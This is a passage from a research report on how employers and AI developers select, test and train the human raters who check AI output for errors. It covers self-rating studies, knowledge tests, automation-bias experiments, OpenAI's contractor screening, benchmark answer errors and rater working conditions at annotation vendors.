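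Measurement noise doesn't explain the weak correlation between self-ratings and test scores. The largest study used a 12-item test with an internal consistency of 0.71 and found a correlation of 0.05. If the self-ratings were equally noisy, correcting for the noise in both would raise the correlation only to 0.07. The same test correlated at 0.59 with another objective test of AI knowledge, so it measures something that self-ratings largely don't reflect.

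The evidence is narrow, though, because all three studies came from one research programme and used versions of the same self-rating questionnaire. The largest study makes up 77% of the weight in the pooled estimate, and its reported correlation doesn't match its reported p-value. Without it, the estimate rises to 0.107 and becomes extremely uncertain. In a separate study of 288 teachers, correlations between parts of a self-rating and parts of a test ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. A weak relationship is therefore more likely than none.

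None of these studies asked anyone to find an error. More specific self-ratings may work better. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people who rated their Python higher fixed more bugs. People can probably rate their knowledge of Python more accurately than their skill with AI.

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. Seventy percent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. About three quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they check its output at least some of the time, for example against other online sources. The survey did not observe anyone checking, and even an honest report of checking is weak evidence of skill, since most people who missed bugs in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment had also made extra checks.

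People's estimates of their own results can be badly wrong too. Fernandes and colleagues gave 246 people 20 reasoning problems from the US law-school admission test and had them consult ChatGPT on each one. On average, participants answered about 13 correctly but thought they had answered about 17 correctly (Dolan, 2025, *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*). In a second study with 452 people, a bonus for an accurate estimate did not remove the error, so half-hearted guessing was not the explanation.

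Among participants who used AI, high and low scorers overestimated their performance by similar amounts. That alone would not change how their self-estimates ranked them. But participants were also highly confident in both their right and wrong answers, and a rater like that can't tell which verdicts to recheck.

Dolan also reports that people who rated their own AI literacy higher were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately. This may partly be because people who rate themselves highly on one thing also do so on another, so the result doesn't establish that learning about AI makes people complacent.

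### A questionnaire about checking AI output

The Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale covers habits instead of general competence. Lau, Low and colleagues (2026) developed it in six studies with 1,341 people, reported in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*. Respondents rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree with each of 13 statements. Five statements are about verifying what AI produces, four about wanting to understand how it works, and four about reflecting on the wider consequences of using it.

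Scores are fairly stable over short periods. First and second scores correlated at 0.70 for 92 people retested after one week, and at 0.65 for another 122 people retested after two weeks. Nobody has yet shown that the differences between people last for months.

In the sixth study, 191 people recruited online filled in the questionnaire and then judged 12 statements from a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Six statements were true and six false, and participants marked each one "correct", "incorrect" or "unsure". For half of the statements, the chatbot gave a working link to a relevant page. For the rest, the link was missing or broken, or it led to an irrelevant page.

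Each extra point on the questionnaire's five-point scale was associated with about 7 percentage points higher accuracy. Questionnaire scores explained 6% of the variation in accuracy, a correlation of about 0.25. That is modest, but the questionnaire predicted accuracy better than self-rated AI literacy did. The 12-item task was probably noisy enough that the measured correlation understates the true one.

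This result is hard to interpret because "unsure" counted as a wrong answer. A person who replaces one "unsure" with a coin flip gains half a correct answer on average, or about 4 percentage points. Replacing two would gain about 8 points without any better checking, which is more than the difference associated with one point on the questionnaire.

The details fit this explanation reasonably well. Questionnaire scores explained 8% of the variation in accuracy when the chatbot didn't link to a relevant page, but only 1%, which was not significant, when it did. Lau and colleagues think high scorers looked for evidence elsewhere, although the instructions said they didn't need to. High scorers did report using slightly more methods of checking. They may also have known more about the topics, which the researchers did not measure, or been more willing to commit to an answer.

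A better version of the task would make everyone choose "correct" or "incorrect" and then rate their confidence. It would also report results for true and false statements separately, because someone who distrusts every statement can get the same overall accuracy as someone who guesses.

Job applicants could also fake their answers, since they can easily guess that an employer wants people who verify things. In one of the studies, questionnaire scores had almost no correlation (0.01) with a measure of people's desire to look good, but those participants had nothing to gain from a high score. Lau and colleagues suggest the scale could help identify people who need support, and they acknowledge that nobody has established how well it predicts performance in applied settings.

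### Tests of knowledge about AI

High scores are harder to fake on a test with right answers than on a self-rating. GLAT, a test of generative AI literacy, has 20 multiple-choice questions and an internal consistency of 0.80 among 355 students. Verí reports that, among 83 people, GLAT scores predicted performance on tasks done with generative AI better than self-rated proficiency with ChatGPT did. The self-ratings had no significant relationship with performance once the researchers accounted for GLAT scores and two other measures.

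These questions test what people know about generative AI, but they don't ask candidates to find a mistake hidden in a long answer. AICOS, a similar test for adults, has 51 questions about understanding, applying, creating and detecting AI, along with ethics and generative AI. Someone could explain how a language model produces text and still overlook the refund bug in a function that totals a member's charges.

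Another test, by Klein-Avraham and colleagues, comes closer to the skill of checking. Some of its 26 questions cover *epistemic knowledge*, which is knowledge of how claims can be justified and how far to rely on them. Among 800 adults in Israel, those with more of this knowledge trusted generative AI less. But lower trust may only make people more willing to flag output as wrong, without improving their ability to tell errors from correct output (d').

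Knowledge about AI could still help raters in specific ways. For example, a person who doesn't know that AI systems invent sources may never think to look up a citation. This is easy to teach, so an employer may do better to explain it to everyone it hires than to reject applicants who don't know it yet.

### Reasoning, thinking styles and subject knowledge

The *cognitive reflection test* measures whether people stop to question an answer that comes quickly to mind. In one question, a farmer has 15 sheep and all but 8 die. People are tempted to answer that 7 are left, but the right answer is 8. Another question is how much dirt is in a hole of a given size, and the answer is none. The tempting wrong answers seem to be the kind of plausible mistakes that a good rater should resist.

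In a study with 376 people, however, Lau and colleagues found no reliable relationship between a four-question version of this test and their questionnaire. The test explained about 1% of the variation, and the relationship ran in the opposite direction from the one expected. The questionnaire may not measure this kind of reflection, but the test also had problems. Many people who take online surveys have seen such questions before, and the sheep question was easy. 84% of participants got it right, compared with 35% for the hole question.

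Two thinking styles correlated with higher questionnaire scores: *need for cognition*, the enjoyment of effortful thinking (0.36), and *actively open-minded thinking*, a willingness to consider alternatives and change one's mind (0.20). But these correlations are between questionnaires and do not measure how often anyone rejects wrong AI advice. If the styles affected accuracy only through the habits that the questionnaire measures, we would expect correlations with accuracy of about 0.36 × 0.25 = 0.09 and 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. The styles could also affect accuracy directly, so these estimates are rough.

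Personality traits are not much better predictors. In two studies, openness to experience and extraversion each correlated with questionnaire scores at between 0.21 and 0.24. Conscientiousness, which employers might expect to matter most for careful checking, correlated at only 0.04 and 0.07.

General mental ability has somewhat better support as a predictor, from the superforecasters and Flores Cruz's readers. But working memory only weakly predicted who found delocalised bugs, and general tests explained very little of the difference in performance between airport screeners. An employer that already recruits graduates or programmers would probably gain even less from such tests, because its applicants differ less in general ability than the public does.

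Subject knowledge is more promising, since errors like the ones about meiosis and aircraft maintenance are hard to catch without it. Employers should test this knowledge directly, because years of experience predicted skill poorly in both radiology and code review. The test should cover the facts and methods raters need for the material. If raters can look everything up during the task, the test should allow that too.

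Accounting researchers measure auditors' version of these traits, *professional scepticism*, with the Hurtt scale. This 30-item questionnaire covers characteristics such as a questioning mind and a willingness to suspend judgment until there is enough evidence. Auditors face much the same problem as raters, since both check plausible material from a source that is usually right. But the scale is another self-report, so high scorers may think of themselves as sceptical without being better at finding errors. Before using it, an employer would need to see how scores relate to both catches and false alarms.

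### A genetic study of automation bias

People differ in how readily they follow wrong advice from a machine. In *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012) looked for a genetic cause. They studied a gene that affects the balance between dopamine and norepinephrine, two chemical messengers in the brain. They tested the DNA of 795 people and chose 100 whose combinations of two variants suggested either low or high activity of the enzyme the gene produces.

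Participants played a simulated military game in which they had ten seconds to choose the most dangerous enemy unit and a friendly unit to attack it. A computer recommended a pair, and participants could click a button to see the distances it had used. In the main part of the experiment, the recommendation was wrong on 40 of 200 trials.

| | Low enzyme activity | High enzyme activity |
|---|---|---|
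| Correct choices without the computer's advice | 83.9% | 82.5% |
| Correct choices when the advice was right | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Correct choices when the advice was wrong | 86.5% | 75.4% |

The two groups did the task about equally well until the computer gave wrong advice. The low-activity group also checked wrong recommendations more than twice as often, while both groups rarely checked correct ones. The experiment's design is useful for a screening test because it measures how well people perform alone, with good advice, and with bad advice. Someone who does well alone and with good advice but badly with bad advice is relying too heavily on the computer.

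The genetic result is much less useful. It comes from a *candidate-gene* study, which picks a gene with a plausible role and compares people who have different versions of it. Many findings from such studies have failed to replicate. Larger genetic studies have generally found that behaviour depends on thousands of variants, each with a tiny effect, and small studies can detect such effects only if they overestimate them.

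If a genetic variant explains 0.1% of the variation in some behaviour, a study would need about 7,800 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. In a study of 100, a result must explain about 4% of the variation to be statistically significant, so any significant result would exaggerate the true effect nearly fortyfold. Parasuraman and colleagues' estimate was 12% of the variation in accuracy on the trials with wrong advice. Choosing people from the genetic extremes can make a real effect easier to detect, but it also makes the gene look more important than it would be among ordinary applicants.

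Chance findings are common when researchers can choose among many genes, variants and outcomes. Differences in ancestry can also mislead researchers, because the frequency of a variant varies between populations that may differ in schooling or familiarity with a task. Parasuraman and colleagues call for replication in larger samples before drawing firm conclusions about selection. They also note that studies of another dopamine-related gene, COMT, found weak and inconsistent links with mental abilities. In the United States, federal law bars most employers from using genetic information in hiring.

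### Solving problems alone and with AI

A person who solves problems well alone may not be the one who does best with an AI system. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, used a form of item response theory that gives each person two abilities. In simplified form, the model is

P(right alone) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

P(right with AI) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(κ − b)))

Here b is the difficulty of the question, θ is the person's ability alone, and κ is their ability when working with a particular AI system. Suppose two people each have a θ of 0, so each has a 50% chance of solving a question of difficulty 0 alone. If one has a κ of 1.5 and the other a κ of 0.5, their chances with AI are 82% and 62%. A test they took without AI would not reveal this difference.

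Riedl and Weidmann applied the model to 667 people who answered questions on subjects such as mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People working alone were right about 56% of the time, according to Northeastern University's *Want to get better at using AI?*, while GPT-4o alone scored 71% and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 39%. After adjusting for the questions' difficulty and people's ability, the researchers estimate that GPT-4o improved people's performance by 29 percentage points and Llama by 23.

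The evidence that working alone and working with AI are separate abilities is fairly strong. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, report that separating them improved a standard measure of the model's predictions by 50.9, about five times the standard error. The two are still related, since people who did well alone also tended to do best with AI, although weaker performers gained more from it. The radiologists studied by Yu and colleagues ranked similarly with and without AI, so testing people alone is still worthwhile.

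*Perspective-taking*, the ability to work out what someone else knows and thinks, predicted how well people did with AI but not how well they did alone. Some participants asked the chatbot to help with "this question" without telling it what the question was. Others explained what they found difficult and asked for help at a suitable level. In the model, the estimated benefit of AI for people with no measured perspective-taking was nil, but that estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from −0.84 to 0.70 on the model's scale. For comparison, the estimated benefit on questions the AI could not solve alone was 0.80.

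That benefit shows that people were not just copying the AI's answers. People who improved more on questions the AI could solve alone also tended to improve more on those it couldn't. But Riedl attributes the effect of perspective-taking largely to better prompts, which lead the AI to write better answers. A rater judging a finished report can't improve it by prompting, so someone could be excellent at getting good answers from an AI and still approve a polished but wrong one.

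Perspective-taking may matter more for raters who can question the system, like the 40 skilled questioners in Recchia and colleagues' first study. Asking the right follow-up question may depend on noticing what the AI has misunderstood or left out. Researchers could test this by giving people a fixed set of flawed answers and then letting them question the system about a second set.

The pilot study *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) points in the same direction. It compared people's AI-assisted forecasts with prices on Polymarket, a prediction market. Most people either deferred to the AI and matched its accuracy, or used it to confirm their own guess and did worse than the AI alone. A minority combined their reasoning with the AI's and matched or beat the market. Perspective-taking, intellectual humility and curiosity distinguished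 this group, but raw cognitive ability did not. The findings conflict somewhat with the Good Judgment Project's results, in which more intelligent people tended to forecast better, although those forecasters worked without AI. Ming calls the findings preliminary and is preparing a replication.

### Tests that an employer could use now

A sample of the actual work is still the best screening test. The table compares several predictors by the expected advantage of the top tenth of candidates, using the same calculation as for the airport tests.

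| Predictor | What it predicted | Correlation | Advantage of the top tenth, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated AI literacy | Score on a test of AI knowledge | 0.055 | 0.10 |
| Working memory | Delocalised bugs found | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale | Accuracy on 12 chatbot statements | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Number of other bugs found | Delocalised bugs found | 0.45 | 0.79 |
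| Editors' ratings of past peer reviews | Planted flaws reported | 0.53 | 0.93 |

The comparison is rough because the outcomes differ and people found both kinds of bugs in the same session, when some may have been trying harder than others. Still, the two strongest predictors are based on performance at a similar task. Verí describes another example, from US Navy robotics training, where a realistic task revealed more about applied AI literacy than generic tests did.

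An employer could therefore begin with a short test of subject knowledge, then give those who pass a set of items from the job, some flawed and some sound. Verí suggests requiring a minimum score on each part of an assessment, so that good knowledge of AI can't make up for poor checking. That seems sensible, but nobody has tested whether it selects better people than a combined score, and a strict minimum on a short test would reject some good candidates by chance.

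The Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale isn't ready to be used for hiring, but an employer could test whether it helps predict the skill. The employer could give the scale to its current raters, promise that their answers won't affect their jobs, and compare their scores with their d' (how well they distinguish errors from correct output) on items with known errors. With about 125 raters, the employer would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25. It would need more if it had already selected its raters carefully, because their skill would vary less, which would weaken the correlation (restriction of range).

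## How laboratories and annotation companies choose and check raters

AI developers have tested prospective raters on samples of the actual work since at least 2022. But they have usually scored applicants' answers by how well they agree with those of their own researchers, and other steps in the process reward credentials, speed or adherence to guidelines. A person can do well on all of these and still miss hidden errors.

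### OpenAI's screening tests of 2022 and 2023

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on the judgments of about 40 contractors from the freelance site Upwork and the annotation company Scale AI. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), candidates had to do four things:

1. Flag sensitive content, such as toxic, sexual or political material, in a set of prompts and answers that the researchers had also labelled.
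2. Rank several AI answers to the same prompt by overall quality, which the researchers had done too.
3. Write answers to a few delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7.
4. Name the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it asked this instead.

OpenAI's rough cut-offs were 75% agreement with the researchers on the flags and rankings and 6 out of 7 for the written answers, but it made the final choice subjectively. The test suits its aim of finding people who would notice harmful output and respect the preferences of different groups. Candidates could earn credit for noticing a false statement only in the ranking task, and only if the researchers had noticed it too.

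A cut-off of 75% is also stricter than it looks, because researchers in an earlier project on summarising text agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Candidates who scored near the cut-off may have passed or failed largely by luck.

The chosen contractors later agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a second group from the same suppliers, whom OpenAI had not screened, agreed 77.3% of the time. The gap is too large for the margins of error to explain, so the screen evidently did not produce a more uniform group. This doesn't necessarily mean the screen failed, because OpenAI wanted raters who were sensitive to different points of view, and the two groups may have compared different answers. The figures don't show which group caught more errors.

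Instructions also affected how raters treated errors. OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness when producing training data, and truthfulness above helpfulness in the final evaluation. A rater producing training data could therefore notice a false claim and still rank that answer first without breaking the rules.

*A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes other developers who used similar methods, picking "super raters" from their best-performing labelers, such as those who agreed most with the researchers. Khan and colleagues also filtered debate judges by agreement, but they measured agreement among the judges themselves.

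OpenAI came closer to testing for subtle errors in a mathematics project described in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Labelers marked each step of an AI-written solution as positive, neutral or negative, and in the main phase they stopped at the first negative step. OpenAI mostly sent them solutions with wrong final answers that the latest version of its reward model had rated highly. Many of the errors therefore looked correct to the model, though not necessarily to a person. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels.

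Before the main phase, each candidate labelled 30 gold questions, in which researchers had marked the steps that someone could reasonably call wrong. OpenAI admitted those who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time. If that means at least 23 of the 30, the chances of passing are:

| Candidate's true rate of agreement | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 85% | 93% |
| 75% | 51% |
| 65% | 12% |

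A test like this removes most weak candidates, but it is too short to pick out the very best of those who pass.

OpenAI then ran the work in ten rounds and mixed 10 to 20 more gold questions into each. It used the results to write teaching material on common mistakes and to remove labelers whose quality had "slipped too far". The paper doesn't give the threshold, but decisions based on so few questions are risky. Suppose a company removes anyone who gets 10 or fewer of 15 gold questions right in a round. A good labeler whose true accuracy stays at 85% has a 6% chance of failing each round and a 47% chance of failing at least one of ten. A labeler who has slipped to 70% fails a given round only about half the time. Adding up each person's results across rounds would avoid many of these wrong decisions.

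OpenAI also showed PRM800K labelers the correct final answer, which most raters don't have. About 87% of the solutions in the main phase had a wrong final answer, so labelers usually knew there was an error and only had to find it. This tests whether labelers can locate an error, but not whether they would suspect one without being told. In the experiment with the password log, reviewers did far better if they knew to look for security problems.

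Both procedures are now outdated. By 2024, OpenAI's models were catching more planted bugs than its experienced contractors, and in 2025 the company published evaluations that relied on doctors, lawyers, engineers and other professionals.

### Professional graders who often disagree

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark that compares AI systems' work with that of human professionals in 44 occupations. The professionals who wrote the tasks needed at least four years' experience and a strong résumé with evidence of promotion or recognition. They also had to complete a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants, and those it accepted averaged 14 years' experience.

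These checks applied to the people who wrote the tasks. The graders compared the finished work without knowing which was AI-made, and the paper describes them only as additional experts in the same occupations. A third group reviewed the tasks before use. OpenAI chose these reviewers mainly from people who had written excellent tasks, then promoted the most skilled to lead reviewers, who helped choose more reviewers. Its researchers spot-checked tasks the reviewers had approved. But someone who writes realistic tasks won't necessarily be good at finding mistakes in another person's, and OpenAI could have tested the reviewers by planting errors in a few tasks.

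Grading was slow, at more than an hour per comparison, and graders often disagreed. OpenAI gave each verdict a score of 1 if the grader preferred the AI's work, 0 if they preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie, and defined agreement as

agreement = 1 − |first grader's score − second grader's score|

The average was 70.8%, which is well above chance but far from consensus. By this formula, two people who chose between 0 and 1 by coin toss would average 50%, and two who picked at random from all three verdicts would average 56%.

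Missed errors are only one possible cause, because graders also judged structure, style and formatting, on which competent people can differ. Three graders assessed each piece of AI work and wrote detailed reasons for their choices. OpenAI could therefore look for factual objections that only one grader raised, ask the other two whether they were right, and count how often each grader made valid objections that the others had missed.

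HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for medical conversations, uses 48,562 criteria that 262 physicians wrote for judging answers in 5,000 conversations (*ClinConsensus*, 2026). In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) reanalysed 60,896 judgments by 186 of those physicians on whether an AI answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They said the criterion was met 77% of the time, and two physicians giving random verdicts at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time.

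The identity of the physician explained only 2.4% of the variation in the verdicts. This figure measures differences in leniency, so it doesn't show that the physicians were about equally good. A measure of leniency can't distinguish a doctor who correctly approves the best 77% of answers from one who approves 77% at random, although the first is excellent and the second useless. In signal detection terms, the 2.4% reflects differences in response bias, and any differences in sensitivity are part of the 82% of variation that neither the physician nor the criterion explained.

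It is hard to tell from the HealthBench data which grader was right, because most cases had only two. But Borgohain and Mariathas found one cause of disagreement that a company could fix. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. A company that removes raters for disagreeing should therefore first check whether its questions are clear.

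### Expert checks that let wrong answers through

Human results on GPQA, an AI benchmark of 448 four-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, are a good argument for checking raters' credentials. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing, even though they had unlimited web access and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

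The hardest part of GPQA, called Diamond, contains only the 198 questions that two experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. The experts worked out the answers themselves, so their answers usually wouldn't match a wrong answer key.

The 2,500 very hard questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) came from contributors competing for a share of $500,000 in prizes. Each question had to be one that leading AI models got wrong. One to three reviewers with graduate degrees then gave feedback on it before organisers and further reviewers approved it. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer fully.

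Suppose 10% of submitted answers are wrong, and an expert working independently gives the listed answer 71% of the time when it is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong. Overall, the expert would give the listed answer about 65% of the time, which matches the score of GPQA's experts. If a question is kept only when two such experts both give the listed answer, about 0.2% of the kept questions have wrong answers. If two reviewers instead read the solution and each notices 40% of the wrong answers, the figure is about 4%. The real gap between the two checks is probably smaller, since experts who learned from the same textbooks can make the same mistake.

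The rule that questions had to defeat AI models increased the share of questions with wrong listed answers, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 5% of submissions have a wrong listed answer, and the models solve 70% of the rest. Of every 100 submissions, about 28 sound questions and all 5 flawed ones get through, so flawed questions make up 15% of those that reach reviewers.

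Outsiders found many errors. By April 2025, Scale AI, which built the exam with the Center for AI Safety, had removed errors that the public reported in a bug bounty. FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI research tools, later compared the chemistry and biology answers with published research and judged about 29% of them wrong or misleading. The exam's makers checked a similar subset themselves and put the figure at 18%, or 25% under a different rule for counting expert objections. In physics, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 questions and found 16 whose listed answer was incorrect or physically impossible. Others had more than one defensible answer. For example, a question on metal fatigue required a maximum number of load cycles. Engineers use either one million or ten million, but the answer key accepted only ten million.

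These results don't show that the reviewers lacked skill, since they weren't required to solve the research-level problems and a few minutes is far too little time to do so. If a company hires people with doctorates but gives them five minutes per item, they won't have time to use the knowledge it is paying for.

Several groups have since revised the exam. FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set, and Alibaba produced *HLE-Verified* (2026), which sorts errors by whether they occur in the question, the answer or the worked solution. One of its categories covers reasoning that looks correct but contains subtle errors. The exam's makers have also released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, now includes HLE-Diamond in its main index and lists the original exam as a legacy test.

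The rejected questions could be useful for testing raters because they contain natural errors that people with graduate degrees missed and others later confirmed. Such errors are otherwise hard to collect. A company would have to alter the questions first, since candidates could look up the published corrections.

### From application to removal at Mercor

Much of the hiring now goes through companies that supply raters to AI developers. Mercor, founded in 2023 as a recruitment platform, is one of the largest. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) also names Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1, and says specialist rates can exceed $150 an hour.

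The most detailed account of Mercor's process comes from *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. It draws on interviews with more than 30 workers, most of them under false names. One worker, Katya, had a video interview with an AI called Melvin, which asked specific questions about the jobs on Katya's résumé. A few weeks later, Katya received an offer that required a contract, a background check and monitoring software on Katya's computer.

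Katya joined hundreds of people who wrote questions for a chatbot, along with ideal answers and *rubrics*, detailed lists of what a good answer must contain. Other workers then reviewed the results. Her next project was to evaluate conversations between a chatbot and its users, many of whom seemed to be practising English. The offer arrived on a Sunday evening, and the induction began 45 minutes after workers signed the contract.

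Nothing in Katya's account of getting the job involved finding an error. The companies also mostly publicize credentials. According to 凤凰网, Scale AI says it has more than 700,000 people with degrees, and Surge advertises lawyers who have argued before the US Supreme Court, senior McKinsey consultants and musicians with platinum records.

Each common step selects for something different:

| Step | What it mainly selects for | How it could also test error-catching |
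|---|---|---|
| Degrees, work history and background checks | Subject knowledge and a truthful résumé | It can't do so directly |
| Interview by an AI | Ability to talk about one's experience | Ask the candidate to criticise a flawed answer |
| Entry test scored against researchers' answers | Agreement with the researchers | Include subtle errors that someone has confirmed independently |
| Gold questions in ordinary work | Skill at catching the errors they contain | Include hard errors and sound items |
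| Review by a second person | Compliance with the project's guidelines | Record whose objections hold up |
| Monitoring software and time limits | Speed and constant activity | It can't do so |

Credentials deserve some weight, since GPQA's non-experts did worse than its experts, but years of experience predicted little about performance among radiologists and code reviewers. A company can at most use credentials to identify people who might be able to understand the material.

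Companies probably get less from second-level review than they could. A count of rejected tasks doesn't distinguish between work sent back for breaking a formatting rule and work sent back because the reviewer found a false claim. If a company assigned finished tasks to reviewers at random and planted errors in a few of them, it could measure the skill of both the reviewers and the workers. Threat image projection tests airport screeners in much the same way.

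### Time limits that punish careful reading

Mercor's workers said that as projects went on, requirements grew, time limits shrank, pay fell, and managers removed people who couldn't keep up. Software called Insightful recorded the activity of Chris, a screenwriter, to the second. The company could deduct time that the program counted as unproductive, and if Chris didn't type for a few minutes, a message appeared to check whether Chris was still working. Such a program can't distinguish idleness from reading a long argument twice before writing anything.

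In the coding experiments by Baum's and Dissanayake's groups, the people who did best also tended to take longer, so removing slow workers may remove some of the best checkers. Other slow workers take longer without doing better. A company could tell the two kinds apart by comparing time with results on gold questions, but not with a time limit alone.

The limits also make the company's time records inaccurate. Chris saw colleagues admit in the group chat that a hard task had taken too long, and by the next day they were gone. So Chris began switching off the timer while reading instructions or after reaching the limit, and kept working unpaid. If enough people do this, a task that takes five hours is recorded as taking three and a half, and the shorter limit seems reasonable to managers.

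Some projects also pay workers for "stumpers", which are questions that a model can't answer. A worker whose reference answer is wrong can also be paid, because a model that answers correctly is then marked wrong. The same incentive was behind the errors in Humanity's Last Exam. The extra reviewers need to solve the problem independently to notice the wrong answer.

### Raters who use AI, and answers that leak

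Annotation companies strictly forbid workers to use AI for their tasks, since customers pay for human judgment. They say they need monitoring software partly to enforce this ban, but it doesn't always work. A retail expert at Mercor had to write questions that AI models couldn't answer, while the time allowed for each fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. The worker switched off the monitor, asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change a question so that it would defeat them, then used another chatbot to make the text sound less like AI. Employees of data companies told 凤凰网 that they constantly struggle to keep out AI-written work.

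Checking agreement between raters may not expose someone who lets an AI do the grading. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval matched human experts 65.7% of the time, only about 5 percentage points less than the experts matched each other. To detect a gap that small reliably in one person's work, a company would need roughly 500 comparisons, or more than 500 hours of grading. The practice could still do a lot of harm, because the AI may miss the same errors as the system it is judging. Gold questions that leading models get wrong would expose it sooner and also show what a person contributes beyond the AI.

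The stricter an entry test is, the larger the share of cheaters among those who pass. Suppose 10% of honest candidates pass, and 5% of all candidates have a leaked answer key or an AI that can solve the test. Of every 1,000 candidates, 95 pass honestly and 50 by cheating, so cheaters make up about a third of those admitted. If half of the honest candidates passed, cheaters would make up less than a tenth. With hundreds of workers on a project and more arriving as others leave, a fixed set of questions is unlikely to stay secret for long. A company can limit the damage by drawing questions from a large bank, retiring questions when scores on them suddenly rise, and retesting people under supervision.

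### Tests of existing staff and tests on AI-written code

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, tested its annotators in 2025 around the time of a round of layoffs. An employer in that position has an advantage over one that tests strangers, since it already holds samples of each person's ordinary work. It can check whether the people who score well on the test also made fewer mistakes in that work before it relies on the scores. If it plans to move staff to different tasks, a test of the new work makes sense, but a low score then doesn't mean that someone did the old job badly. The threat of dismissal also gives people a strong reason to share answers or use AI.

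Some employers now ask programming candidates to review AI-written code. This tests the skill more directly than any other step described here, but a single interview has room for only a few bugs. If candidates' results on three bugs were as closely related as results on the two security flaws in the password experiment, the test's reliability would be about 0.56, and the true figure is probably lower. The employer also needs to include sound code and count false alarms.

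### The missing evidence and the cost of getting it

OpenAI did not show for InstructGPT, PRM800K or GDPval that people with better entry scores later caught more errors. Researchers may be able to check this for PRM800K, because OpenAI released the whole dataset, including its quality-control labels. If the records identify individual labelers, researchers could correlate their scores on the 30 entry questions with their scores on later gold questions. The correlation would understate the test's value, since OpenAI turned away everyone who scored below 75%.

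A vendor with evidence that its screen worked would have an excellent sales argument. But elaborate screening is expensive, and whether it pays depends largely on how long people stay. Suppose each item takes an hour to judge, as in GDPval, and raters earn $50 an hour. A test with 20 flawed and 20 sound items costs $2,000 per candidate. If the company keeps one candidate in ten, it spends $20,000 per hire and, with the spread of skill assumed earlier, raises the average catch rate from 60% to 72%. The alternative is to hire average raters and pay a second one to check the same work. If 10% of the items are flawed and the second rater's misses are independent of the first's, the two options compare like this:

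| | Rater judges 1,000 items | Rater judges 80 items |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the work | 100 | 8 |
| Errors an average rater catches | 60 | about 5 |
| Extra errors caught through selection, for $20,000 | 12 | about 1 |
| Extra errors caught by a second rater | about 10, for $20,000 | about 2, for $4,000 |

Selecting raters with a test is slightly better than adding a second rater when the work lasts about half a year full-time. For two weeks of work, a second rater catches more errors at a fifth of the cost. Raters with the same training will miss some of the same errors, so a second rater is less valuable than it appears in the table. The test costs much less per error caught if the selected rater stays for several years.

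Many projects are short and unpredictable. Katya's first one stopped after two days, and managers cancelled it soon afterwards. A vendor that needs several hundred people within a day can't give them a week of tests, and few experienced professionals would take a week of tests for a job that might be cancelled. Customers can also verify a law degree much more easily than the share of errors a rater catches, so vendors have a reason to spend money recruiting people with impressive credentials.

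A vendor with 30,000 contractors could use each contractor's test result for many projects in the same field. It could also spread the cost by planting known errors in the first few weeks of paid work instead of giving everyone a long test at the start. An AI developer has another reason to pay for better checking, because a missed error in training data can teach the model to repeat it, while the vendor may never hear about it.

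## Trials of training

An employer that can't afford elaborate screening may prefer to train the raters it already has. To show that a course works, a trial must show that raters are better at telling flawed items from sound ones (a higher d') when tested on new material weeks or months later. The trial also needs a randomly assigned untrained group for comparison, because people often improve the second time they take a similar test.

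Trials often neglect false alarms. Suppose a rater catches 60% of errors before a course and 75% after it, while their false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 20%. Their sensitivity (d') barely changes, from 1.53 to 1.52, so they have only become more willing to flag items. In 1,000 items with 50 errors, they would catch seven or eight more errors and raise 95 more false alarms.

### The dispute over misinformation games

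Psychologists have argued over this problem with games that teach people to spot misinformation. In Bad News, the best known of these games, players run a fake news site and learn six techniques, such as impersonation and spreading conspiracy theories. In early studies, players rated false headlines as less reliable after playing than before.

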